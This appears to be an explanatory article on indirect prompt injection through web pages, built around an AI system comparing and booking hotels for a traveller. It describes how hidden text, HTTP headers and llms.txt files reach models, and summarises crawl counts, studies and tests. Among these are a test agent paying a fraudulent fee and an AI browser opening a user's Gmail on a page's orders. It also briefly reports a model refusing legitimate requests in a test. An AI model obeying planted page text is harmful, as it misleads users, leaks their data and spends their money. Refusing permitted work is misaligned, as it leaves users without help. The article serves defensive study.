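# Prompt injection through web pages, and how human oversight changes the risk

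## What is prompt injection through a web page, and what are the three ways of working?

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions that neither its user nor its developer gave. In the indirect form, somebody places that text in material the model reads for a task, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. For example, a hotel's web page can look ordinary to human visitors but contain instructions for any AI system that reads it. The possible damage depends on how people use the model. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user, while a system that can open pages, fill in forms and send messages can take actions the user never asked for, which a person may or may not see before they happen.

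### Models, context, tool calls and agents

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build an answer. The model's context is all the text and images available to it when it produces its next output. In a chat product, the context usually holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any outside material added during the conversation.

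On its own a model produces only output for someone to read. To let it do things, developers describe a set of tools in the context, and the model can then write a request to use one: fetch this page, run this command, send this message. Such a request is a tool call. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a short formula for systems built like this: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

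Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) formalize the loop in *AGENTSYS*. In each round, the model uses the current context to choose whether to stop or call a tool. If it calls a tool, the software appends the whole turn, including the tool's result, to the context: c(k) = c(k−1) ⊕ τ(k), where c(k) is the context after round k and τ(k) is the record of that round. In this standard design, nothing is removed from the context, so a page that the agent fetched in round one is still part of the input when it decides what to do in round ten. Because the model only requests actions and other software executes them, a developer can make that software wait and ask a person for permission first. The message requesting permission is called a permission prompt.

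### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that build database commands by joining their own text with a user's input. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was told to translate a passage and instead followed a command inside it. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem after SQL injection because developers were similarly joining their own instructions and a customer's text into one string. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but in an April 2023 update judged it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current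 architecture.

A database engine handles commands and stored values separately, but a language model processes all text in the same way. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text came from the user or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can mark some text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying technology does not separate data from instructions.

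*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) states this as a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "book" has the same embedding whether the traveller typed it or a hotel did. The theorem considers an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, when both are equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when both sources produce the same distribution of representations and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the observer is still wrong at least one time in twenty on average.

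Instructions and data share a vocabulary, so their bare embeddings are certain to overlap. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap continues in the deeper layers, where a word's representation also reflects the words around it. On that assumption, the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often any given model goes wrong. It also does not apply to systems in which something outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead. A person answering a permission prompt could make that decision, provided they have more information than the model's own account of what it is doing.

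Chat products try to supply the missing boundary by labelling each part of the context as the developer's, the user's, the model's own or a tool's output, and models are trained to rank these roles by authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how strongly the labels register inside a model. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the labels' effect. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the classifiers identified passages of the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels and 83% with the labels removed, so the model was inferring who was speaking mostly from the style of the text.

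This can cause trouble even without an attacker. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes in a text, asks for a revision and adds a casual remark on the next line. Every model sometimes included the remark in the revised text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. In one case, a model reworded a user's aside about having barely slept and put it in the middle of a technical question. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly improve any model's results. Putting explicit markers around the pasted text significantly improved results for 19 of the 20 models, with Claude Opus 4.8's rate falling from 19.0% to 2.0% and GPT-5.6-sol's from 32.0% to 11.7%. Both rates fell to zero when the prompt also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers.

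So a model can respect a clearly marked boundary fairly well when nobody is trying to break it, but a security measure also has to withstand attackers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary.

### The indirect form, and a hotel booking

In the 2022 examples, the user was also the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which a third party writes the text, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no access to a user's computer or account can influence the model by publishing text that it is likely to retrieve. The researchers demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built themselves. They also covered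 text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat, so the attack did not require software that browses by itself. The effects they described ranged from slanted summaries to misuse of any tools the application had.

That range has since widened. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) defines "web agents" to include search features in chatbots as well as systems that navigate pages and operate the buttons on them. Text on a page can steer the actions of systems that navigate pages, as well as bias their answers.

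Suppose a traveller asks an AI system to compare five hotels and book a quiet one for a weekend, with breakfast, under a fixed price. One of the five hotels' pages contains an injected instruction, a passage that its author meant for AI readers. The author wants either to get the hotel recommended whatever the traveller's criteria, or to have the traveller's details, such as a phone number and card number, sent to someone who should not have them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes nearly the same case, in which a user is researching a holiday and text in a comment or review is meant to produce a wrong recommendation or obtain the user's card details. A biased answer is enough to get the hotel recommended, but obtaining the details requires an action by the software or by a traveller whom the answer has misled.

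### Three workflows

How far either aim can get depends on who does what between the page and the booking.

| Workflow | Who fetches the page | Who decides on an action | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person | The person | The person |
| Semi-automatic | The model, by tool calls | The model proposes, the person approves or refuses | Software, after approval |
| Fully agentic | The model, by tool calls | The model | Software, without waiting for a person |

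In the manual workflow, the traveller opens the five pages, copies their text into a chat, reads the comparison and books on the hotel's own site. In the semi-automatic workflow, an agent opens the pages and proposes to fill in a booking form, and the traveller allows or refuses each step. In the fully agentic workflow, the traveller states the request and comes back to a confirmation. A chatbot with a search feature fits none of the three exactly, since it fetches pages itself but leaves every booking and message to the person. In terms of potential harm, it is closest to the manual workflow.

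*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes finer distinctions, with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its "approver" has less to do than the person in the semi-automatic workflow, because an agent at that level asks only when it is stuck or reaches a consequential step. The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so the same model with the same tools can ask before every step or never ask.

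One product can therefore offer more than one workflow. Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, lets users choose between workflows in a drop-down menu. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the settings. Despite its name, "Manually approve" is a loose version of the semi-automatic workflow. The user can approve a plan that lists the sites and the approach, and Claude then works within that plan, asking again only before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. "Automatically approve" replaces the person's approval with an automated check, but goes back to asking the user if the check keeps blocking actions. Under "Skip all approvals", neither a person nor an automated check reviews the actions. For any site they trust, users can also save an allow-rule, which lets a class of actions run without asking again.

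A person can thus be answering prompts at the start of a session but not by the end. For repeated tasks, Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* suggests refining the task in the asking mode and moving to a more permissive mode once the user is confident in it. That confidence comes mostly from harmless pages, so it is weak evidence about how the agent will handle a page written to misdirect it. The extension's side panel now starts in the automatic mode, according to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome Safely*.

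### Four factors in the risk

For the hotel's passage to hurt the traveller, it has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, and nobody, human or automated, may stop the action that results. The damage then depends on what the action was. As a formula:

expected harm = P(text reaches the model) × P(model follows it, given that it arrives) × P(nobody stops the action, given that the model follows) × harm done by the action

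Each factor has its own causes. Whether the passage arrives depends on which pages somebody opens and how software converts a page into text for the model. The last factor depends on the tools the model can use. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Companies' rules for their products affect different factors. Anthropic bars its browser extension from making purchases in any mode, which limits the harm an action can do. OpenAI's agent pauses for confirmation before a purchase, which gives the traveller a chance to stop it.

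The factors are not independent, because the way the text reaches the model changes the chance that the model follows it. Multiplying figures from separate studies can therefore mislead. Wen and colleagues tested agents without defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. In runs of four rounds, the rate was 60.53% when the instruction arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third. They attribute the difference to early text staying in the context for every later decision. Part of the difference is probably due to late instructions leaving the agent few rounds in which to carry them out.

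*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to the hotel example. A provider controlled only the text attached to its own offer, GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and a simulated user made the final decision. Compared with neutral text, the provider's text raised the share of cases in which the user authorised its offer by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in two others. Some of that rise must come from the assistant recommending the offer more often. But the assistant also gave reasons that fitted the user's needs, and replays of the decisions indicated that this fit mattered. A model that follows an injected instruction can therefore weaken the user's check that was supposed to catch it. The simulated users were language models, so the size of the effect on real travellers is unknown.

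Changing the workflow affects several factors at once. An agent that browses alone may open pages the traveller would have skipped, and nobody is there who might refuse the result. Adding permission prompts doesn't simply reverse this, because people pay less attention as prompts pile up, which is known as approval fatigue. An attack success rate usually measures only the second factor, whether the agent follows the injected text, because the testers have already put that text in front of it. An agent that follows one injected instruction in a hundred may still be a poor choice for a traveller who has given it a card number and has no one to check its work.

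## How does an instruction on a web page reach the model?

A page from the hotel's server always passes through software before it reaches the model. This software keeps some parts of the page and discards others, and the parts it keeps often differ from what a human visitor sees.

### From the server to the context

When a browser or an agent's fetch tool requests a page, the server sends back headers followed by a body. The headers are short labelled lines that tell the receiving software things like the type of file and how long to store a copy. The body of a web page is HTML, which is the page's text with tags that mark headings, links and images. A browser doesn't show the headers on the page, but a fetch tool may pass them straight to the model. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a report for the security company Signals Corps, points out that most earlier research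 had looked only at the page itself. Another security company, Palo Alto Networks, had listed ten ways of delivering injected instructions, none of which used headers.

Servers can also send different pages to different visitors. Andrews examined the headers of 217 million responses from a public web archive and found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot. On 136 of those sites, the server had classified it as one. The headers don't show whether these sites gave bots different text, but a server that can tell bots from people could do so. A user who opened the same address to check on an agent would then find nothing wrong.

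The HTML contains a lot of content that visitors never see. Developers leave comments in it, which browsers ignore. Metadata supplies the title and description that appear when somebody shares a link. Structured data repeats the main facts, such as a hotel's name, address and prices, in a fixed format for search engines. Images can have alternative text, which screen readers read aloud to blind users. Styling rules, which tell the browser how to display the page, can also make text tiny, match its colour to the background or hide it completely. Most of this has a legitimate purpose. For example, the same rules hide a menu until somebody clicks on it.

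Raw HTML is long, and most of it is irrelevant to the user's question, so many tools convert the page before giving it to a model. The simplest converters strip out the tags and keep the text between them. They don't apply the styling, so text hidden from visitors comes out looking like any other text. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers, five of them out of a visitor's sight. The conversion dropped the instruction in a comment and the one in an image's alternative text. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, alongside the collection days. Visitors saw a subscription price of £52, but the model also received an instruction, a few lines below the price, to tell the user that the subscription was free.

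This was one page on one person's system, though in earlier tests Saxton had found that hidden text came through every extractor. Converting the page to Markdown, a light notation that keeps headings and links, doesn't remove hidden text either. Firecrawl, which sells web-fetching software for agents, warns that this conversion can make malicious text visible but leaves it in the data. Other kinds of file can also contain text that is extracted but doesn't show on the page. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an algebra quiz in PDF form and asked for worked answers. In one version, both assistants solved a sixth problem that didn't show on the page but was in the text that software extracts from the file.

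A more elaborate tool loads the page in a real browser, waits for it to render, and gives the model an outline that labels headings, buttons and text boxes. Khodayari and colleagues call this a snapshot. Unlike plain text, it preserves some information about what is visible and what a user could click.

Some browser agents work from a screenshot instead. The image contains only what the browser drew in the captured area, so it leaves out headers, comments, metadata and undisplayed text. A screenshot is closer to what a person sees than any other form of the page, but a model may still pick up text that a person would miss because its colour is so close to the background. The screenshot also includes any instruction in plain view, such as one in a guest's review.

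### Copying, fetching and browsing

A traveller who copies the hotel's text into a chat gets roughly what the browser displayed, without headers, comments or undisplayed passages. Text that matches its background colour is also copied if it lies inside the selection, and it usually becomes readable in the chat box. The traveller could notice it there, but may well not when pasting five long pages. A user who uploads a file doesn't have even that chance, because the assistant's software extracts the text out of the user's sight, as happened with Howard's quiz.

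A chat assistant's fetch tool converts the server's response to text, and the tool's developer decides in advance which parts of the page the model receives. Users rarely see this text. In some products, a second model summarises the page and the main model receives only the summary. The summary may omit an injected instruction, but the summarising model has still read it, which could distort the summary.

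What reaches the model also depends on the task. In October 2026, Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a site with instructions in its headers. An everyday task such as checking whether the site was up was enough for the model to receive the headers. By default, none of the three models acted on them. When the user's prompt told the models to follow the site's directions, they followed the instructions in the headers in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can receive and carry out instructions from headers that visitors don't see.

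Saxton asked the same system the bin-collection question from a phone, in a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent. The research agent had far more tools with which to do damage, since it could run commands, write files and send email. The same four instructions reached the model each time. In all three runs, the system gave the right prices, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails or agents and found none.

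When an agent chooses its own pages, the content it reads can also affect where it goes next. Andrews found 7,959 sites with a header aimed at AI systems, and 7,271 of them used it to point the agent to another resource. Usually this was llms.txt, a file that describes a site for AI readers. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of these files, two thirds of them produced by a plugin. A few contained prompt injections. Signals Corps examined the files of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two. Nearly all of these files are benign, but few human visitors have any reason to open one, so a malicious file could stay up for a long time before anybody noticed.

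An agent that works in the user's own browser can also go from a public page to a private one. In October 2025 Willison discussed tests by the browser company Brave and reproduced part of a log in which an AI browser, after reading instructions on a web page, began opening the user's Gmail to find the subject of the latest email so that it could include it in a request to another site. A user who had pasted the same page into a chat would have had to find the subject and send the request by hand.

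### How much injected text is on the web

Khodayari and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to count injected instructions. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one site's address). The search gave 27,860 matches, of which the researchers confirmed 12,075. They discarded the rest, which included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. They added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

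Only the Common Crawl data can show how common such text is, because the researchers searched the other two services for the phrases themselves. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages had at least one instance, or about one page in 124,000. The traveller's five hotel pages are therefore very unlikely to include one by chance, but an attacker could deliberately build a page for people looking for quiet hotels.

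The host total is harder to interpret than the page total. One template, written to make a model repeat a fixed string endlessly, accounts for 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, and one header name, X-LLM, appears on 1,017. These are almost certainly the same thing, in which case about half of the hosts may trace back to a single operator or product. Templates are heavily reused across the rest of the data too. The researchers sorted the instances into 363 templates, and 54 of them cover 95% of all cases.

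Headers held 7,887 of the instances, or 51%. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) cautions that this share describes the combined sources. In the study's own figures, headers make up about 45% of the instances from Common Crawl and about 75% of those from Censys and Shodan. The researchers reviewed the matches in page bodies but accepted every header match as genuine, reasoning that such phrases have no place in a standard header.

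About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments, metadata and structured data. The other 4,608 were in ordinary HTML elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they found that styling hid 2,703 of these instances and 236 were visible. Most of the rest were gone. Their definition of hidden is broad, though. It includes text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, a common accessibility threshold that plenty of readable grey text fails, and text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a visitor might reach by scrolling.

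Site operators placed 80.6% of the instances in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. For the traveller, these groups correspond to the hotel's own site, its listing on a booking platform and a guest's review. User posts contained only 220 instances, but these were spread over 81 hosts, while those in hosted material came from 25. A traveller who trusts a well-known booking site is trusting its managers, who may not know what the reviews contain.

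Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by aim. One instance can have several aims, so the figures add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots, for example in forms and forums | 3,096 | 245 |
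| Replace the model's task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

The main targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy sites in bulk. Many of the people who wrote the instructions seem to have wanted to keep these programs away or spoil what they collected. A traveller's assistant can read the same text by accident and produce a garbled answer. The hotel that wants to be recommended whatever the criteria belongs with the 1,521 cases of promotion. Attempts to obtain secrets were less than a hundredth as common, and most sought the developer's standing instructions, not a customer's card number. The first row also includes 157 instances with commands meant to do damage, such as deleting files or database tables. These commands matter only if the agent can run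 them.

Injected text tends to stay up. Among pages that contained an injected instruction in October 2025 and had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had one in that copy. This figure leaves out pages whose injected text was removed before October 2025. About a third of the instances in ordinary HTML elements were no longer there by January 2026, though some of those sites may have been withholding the text from automated browsers. The researchers tried to rule this out by reloading pages and checking them by hand.

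### How often models followed it

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether this text has any effect by asking models to summarise 100 real pages, each containing a different injected instruction. They gave each page in four forms to 13 models, 11 of them open models of various sizes and two closed. They checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

| Form of the page | What the model receives | Followed the injected instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
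|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Text without the markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the page as drawn | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | Text, tags, comments and scripts | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The retrieved page together with its headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The study's headline figure of 8% is the share of plain-text instructions that the three small models followed. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of them. Across all four forms of instruction, small models complied in 4.2% of runs and closed models in 0.6%.

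Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between the forms to structure. HTML shows the model that a sentence sits in a comment or an undisplayed block, which is a reason for suspicion, while plain text presents it as part of the article. This is plausible, but the comparison is complicated because many runs with HTML and raw responses failed when the long pages did not fit into the model's context window. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. This correction is rough, since the small models, which were the most likely to comply, also failed most often.

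The snapshot is a cleaner comparison because few of those runs failed, but its lower rate has another possible explanation. An outline of the page as drawn may leave out text that isn't displayed, in which case the model never received the instruction. Stripping a page down to plain text usually removes comments and always removes headers, so some of the 100 instructions may also have been missing from that format. The rate among those that did reach the model would then be higher than 3.9%. Either explanation would lead a developer to much the same choice of format, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how often a model follows an instruction it has read.

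The closed models also pointed out the injected instruction in their answers in 25.1% of runs, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German. Because the task was only to summarise, the trials measured changed answers and did not test whether a model with tools would have acted on the instruction. Rates for full agents can be higher or lower.

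### Why the counts differ

*AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 report from Google, describes a search of the same archive. The researchers looked for well-known injection phrases, had the company's Gemini model judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. They also found benign instructions from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. They repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

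Google published no absolute numbers with that percentage, so it could describe growth from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Three months is also a short period, and the archive does not contain the same pages in every edition. The rise is some evidence of growing interest among attackers. It can't be combined with the 15,387 instances to calculate how many malicious pages there are now, because Google was counting something narrower.

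The 217 million responses Andrews examined were a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Of the 7,959 sites with a header aimed at AI systems, only 30 had made an injection attempt, and Andrews classed 22 of those as pranks. Khodayari and colleagues counted 5,408 header instances in about half of an edition. The two counts can both be right because a server may attach the same header to every page it sends, so one operator's prank can turn into thousands of instances. The studies are not far apart when counted by host, since all the instances that site operators had placed in the October 2025 data, in headers and page bodies together, came from only 179 hosts.

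In April 2026, Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, described ten live pages found by the company's monitoring in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The attackers wanted, among other things, a $5,000 payment, the deletion of files, a secret key and free advertising. Four of the passages were in comments, four were hidden by styling, one was in the metadata and one was in plain sight. Because the company selected these cases for their interest, they give a good idea of what attackers are trying but can't be used to estimate how often. They may also overlap with the cases in the Khodayari data. One of the ten pages tries to make AI systems send their users to its own site, and a template with the same aim accounts for 1,262 instances on a single host in that data.

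Sewani takes the repeated use of the same templates as a sign of organised tooling. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compared the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Copying would explain the repetition at least as well, since pranksters and site owners who dislike scrapers reuse templates as heavily as people who want money.

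Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for familiar phrases to find their cases. Such searches return many harmless articles, because people who write about prompt injection use the same phrases as people who attempt it. They also miss instructions in unfamiliar wording. A passage that recommended a hotel in ordinary sales language, for example, would probably match nothing. The archive lacks most social media and pages behind a login, and the text searches could not detect instructions inside images. The published counts are therefore minimums for one conspicuous kind of text, and nobody has a good estimate of how much else exists.

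### Planted text and proven harm

None of these scans recorded an agent that did what a page's author wanted. Sewani concludes that all ten cases end in a real-world action, but the post documents only the pages, not any agent that obeyed them or any victim.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns. In the first, a fraudulent site posed as software documentation and was designed to rank high in search results, where a coding agent might find it. Hidden text and structured data on the site presented a $3 payment as a routine step in fixing an error. The second campaign used a copy of the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text meant to make AI systems treat the copy as the official site.

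Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and paying, gave it no spending limit and ran it against the first site in a sealed test environment. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested. Two of the 26 wrongly judged the fake DeBank site legitimate in some tests, but none did when they could compare it with the real site. It is unknown whether either attack fooled an agent outside the laboratory. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the requested payment, and Zscaler suggests that the wallet may have been used in earlier frauds. Human visitors to the first site could also see its payment options, so even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person.

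Retellings can easily lose these distinctions. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, reports that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, but Zscaler's report shows neither. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a news story on the same research, makes clear that the payments took place in Zscaler's tests.

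The best field evidence that agents act on text they fetch comes from a case with no injected instruction. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Alon Hertz scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Hertz found 8,265 documentation files for AI readers, and 120 of them named software packages or domains that nobody had registered. The companies had published these files in good faith. Hertz registered some of the unregistered names and put harmless packages there that only reported back when somebody installed them.

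The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens more followed from other large firms and from startups. The packages recorded which program had started each installation, and these included the coding agents Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Text from a website had therefore led to software running inside real companies, which counts of injected instructions can't show. The agents were following documentation that their users probably wanted them to follow, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a hostile passage. Knowing which program ran a command also doesn't establish whether a person had approved it first.

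## What can go wrong when a person does all the acting?

In the manual workflow, the model can't book a room, pay a deposit or send a message. An injected instruction can therefore hurt the traveller only by changing the model's answer, and only if the traveller acts on it. The hotel could still achieve both of its possible aims, which are to get an undeserved recommendation and to get the traveller's card number.

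### How the harm passes through the answer

Suppose the traveller has pasted the five hotels' pages into a chat. The injected instruction could slant the comparison so that the hotel comes first although another is quieter and cheaper. It could make the model omit a fact, such as a guest's complaint about the nightclub next door, or falsely claim that breakfast is included. It could also put a link in the answer to a copy of a booking site, where the traveller would type their card number into the attacker's form.

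Slanted recommendations are the best studied of these. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested how easily an edited web page can produce them. They asked two Claude models for ranked shortlists, including the top five mid- to high-end hotels in a European capital, and saved the pages that the models retrieved. An automated attacker then edited one saved page to move a chosen business to first place. It had up to 20 attempts per trial and saw the new ranking after each one. The business came first in 62 of 124 trials, but in none of 160 runs with the original pages. Only 12 trials succeeded at the first attempt, so the result depended heavily on retries.

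Plain false claims generally worked better than instructions. False claims in a page's visible text moved the business up the shortlist by 0.96 on average, on a scale where 1 is about the shortlist's whole length. Instructions in the same position moved it up by 0.21. The trials assumed that the model had already retrieved the edited page, which an attacker on the live web can't count on.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found a similar pattern in 13 models. They placed false pages in the search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The answers recommended the attacker's product in 13.4% of cases on average, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden instructions worked in only 0.3% of cases, while three false sources that cited one another worked in 37.2%.

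A false claim on a web page reaches the traveller by the same route as a prompt injection, but it doesn't tell the model to do anything, so training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does little against it. Even a clearly labelled advertisement can change a model's answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases, in which such an advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

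These studies measured answers, and a slanted answer does harm only if someone relies on it. There is some evidence that people do. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), an article on undisclosed advertising in chatbot answers, reports that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions.

Omissions are harder to study because testers usually look for something the answer contains. When one hotel moves into a shortlist of five, another is left out. Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's aim, compared with an answer based on clean search results. Among answers where the sources that cited one another failed to win a recommendation, 15.0% had still moved by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For hidden instructions the figure was 2.5%, which may be mostly ordinary variation between answers. A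 traveller might get an answer that recommends no particular hotel but plays down the reasons to avoid one.

False claims can reach answers quickly. In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) describes an experiment where researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, although posts on other topics mostly had no effect. How the model words a false claim also matters. In one trial by Caville and colleagues, false review figures first brought a tour operator to second place, and the model attributed them to the business. Once the operator reached first place, the model stated the figures as fact, without indicating that they came from an interested party.

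A bad link can do the traveller more harm than a bad recommendation. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Podqi did not present these cases as prompt injection, but they show that a chatbot can send a customer to a fraudulent shop even if it cannot buy anything itself.

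For a software user, the equivalent of the link is a command. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues planted pages about an invented add-on for AI agents. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it and gave the exact installation command in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without planted pages. So a model can look safe in such a test partly because it also refuses legitimate requests.

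### What protects the traveller

The traveller's first protection is that the model has very little private information to leak. Its context contains only the five pages and the request, so an injected instruction can't extract a card number unless the traveller has typed one in. The traveller also works slowly and reads few pages, and so is unlikely to come across an injected instruction by chance. This does little to protect against a hotel that has written its page for people making exactly this request.

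Booking is a separate decision, and it takes the traveller back to a source the model didn't write. If the answer wrongly promised breakfast, the hotel's own booking form will probably show breakfast as an extra. Quietness is much harder to check. As Caville and colleagues point out, travellers often can't judge a hotel before they have stayed in it. Someone who knows the street, or has a friend who does, has an advantage that reading the answer carefully can't replace.

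The traveller also makes these checks only on hotels they are still considering. Caville and colleagues cite field evidence from the travel site Expedia that an option's rank affects whether customers look at it. A traveller may carefully verify the price and cancellation terms of the top-ranked hotel and never learn that a quieter one has dropped off the list.

Asking the same assistant to check its work protects a person less than they might expect. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology, and had a separate model rate the same answers without knowing whether there had been an attack. For answers that recommended the attacker's product, the models' own ratings averaged 0.61 out of 1, while the separate model's averaged 0.30. For the other answers, the two averages were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. Checking a different source is therefore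 better than asking a second question in the same chat, although the separate rater was also a language model.

### What the traveller can't see

Reading the page first doesn't help if the injected instruction is invisible. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, notes that many academic papers contain hidden text meant for AI systems. A reviewer could read all of such a paper, ask an assistant for a second opinion, and not realise that hidden text had made that opinion favourable.

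Hidden text can affect how an AI assistant does an ordinary task. In November 2026, Howard gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz, in a PDF rather than a web page, with a sixth problem that human readers couldn't see. Both assistants solved it. Howard also made the same neutral request in new sessions, using a version that looked identical but had no hidden text, and neither assistant added a sixth problem.

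The altered file contained other hidden requests, including one for the assistant's identity and version and another involving a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly complied with these. Codex stated that it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but it still solved the extra sixth problem, probably because that problem looked like part of the job. A hidden passage on a hotel's page could exploit the same weakness by looking like one more fact to weigh in the comparison.

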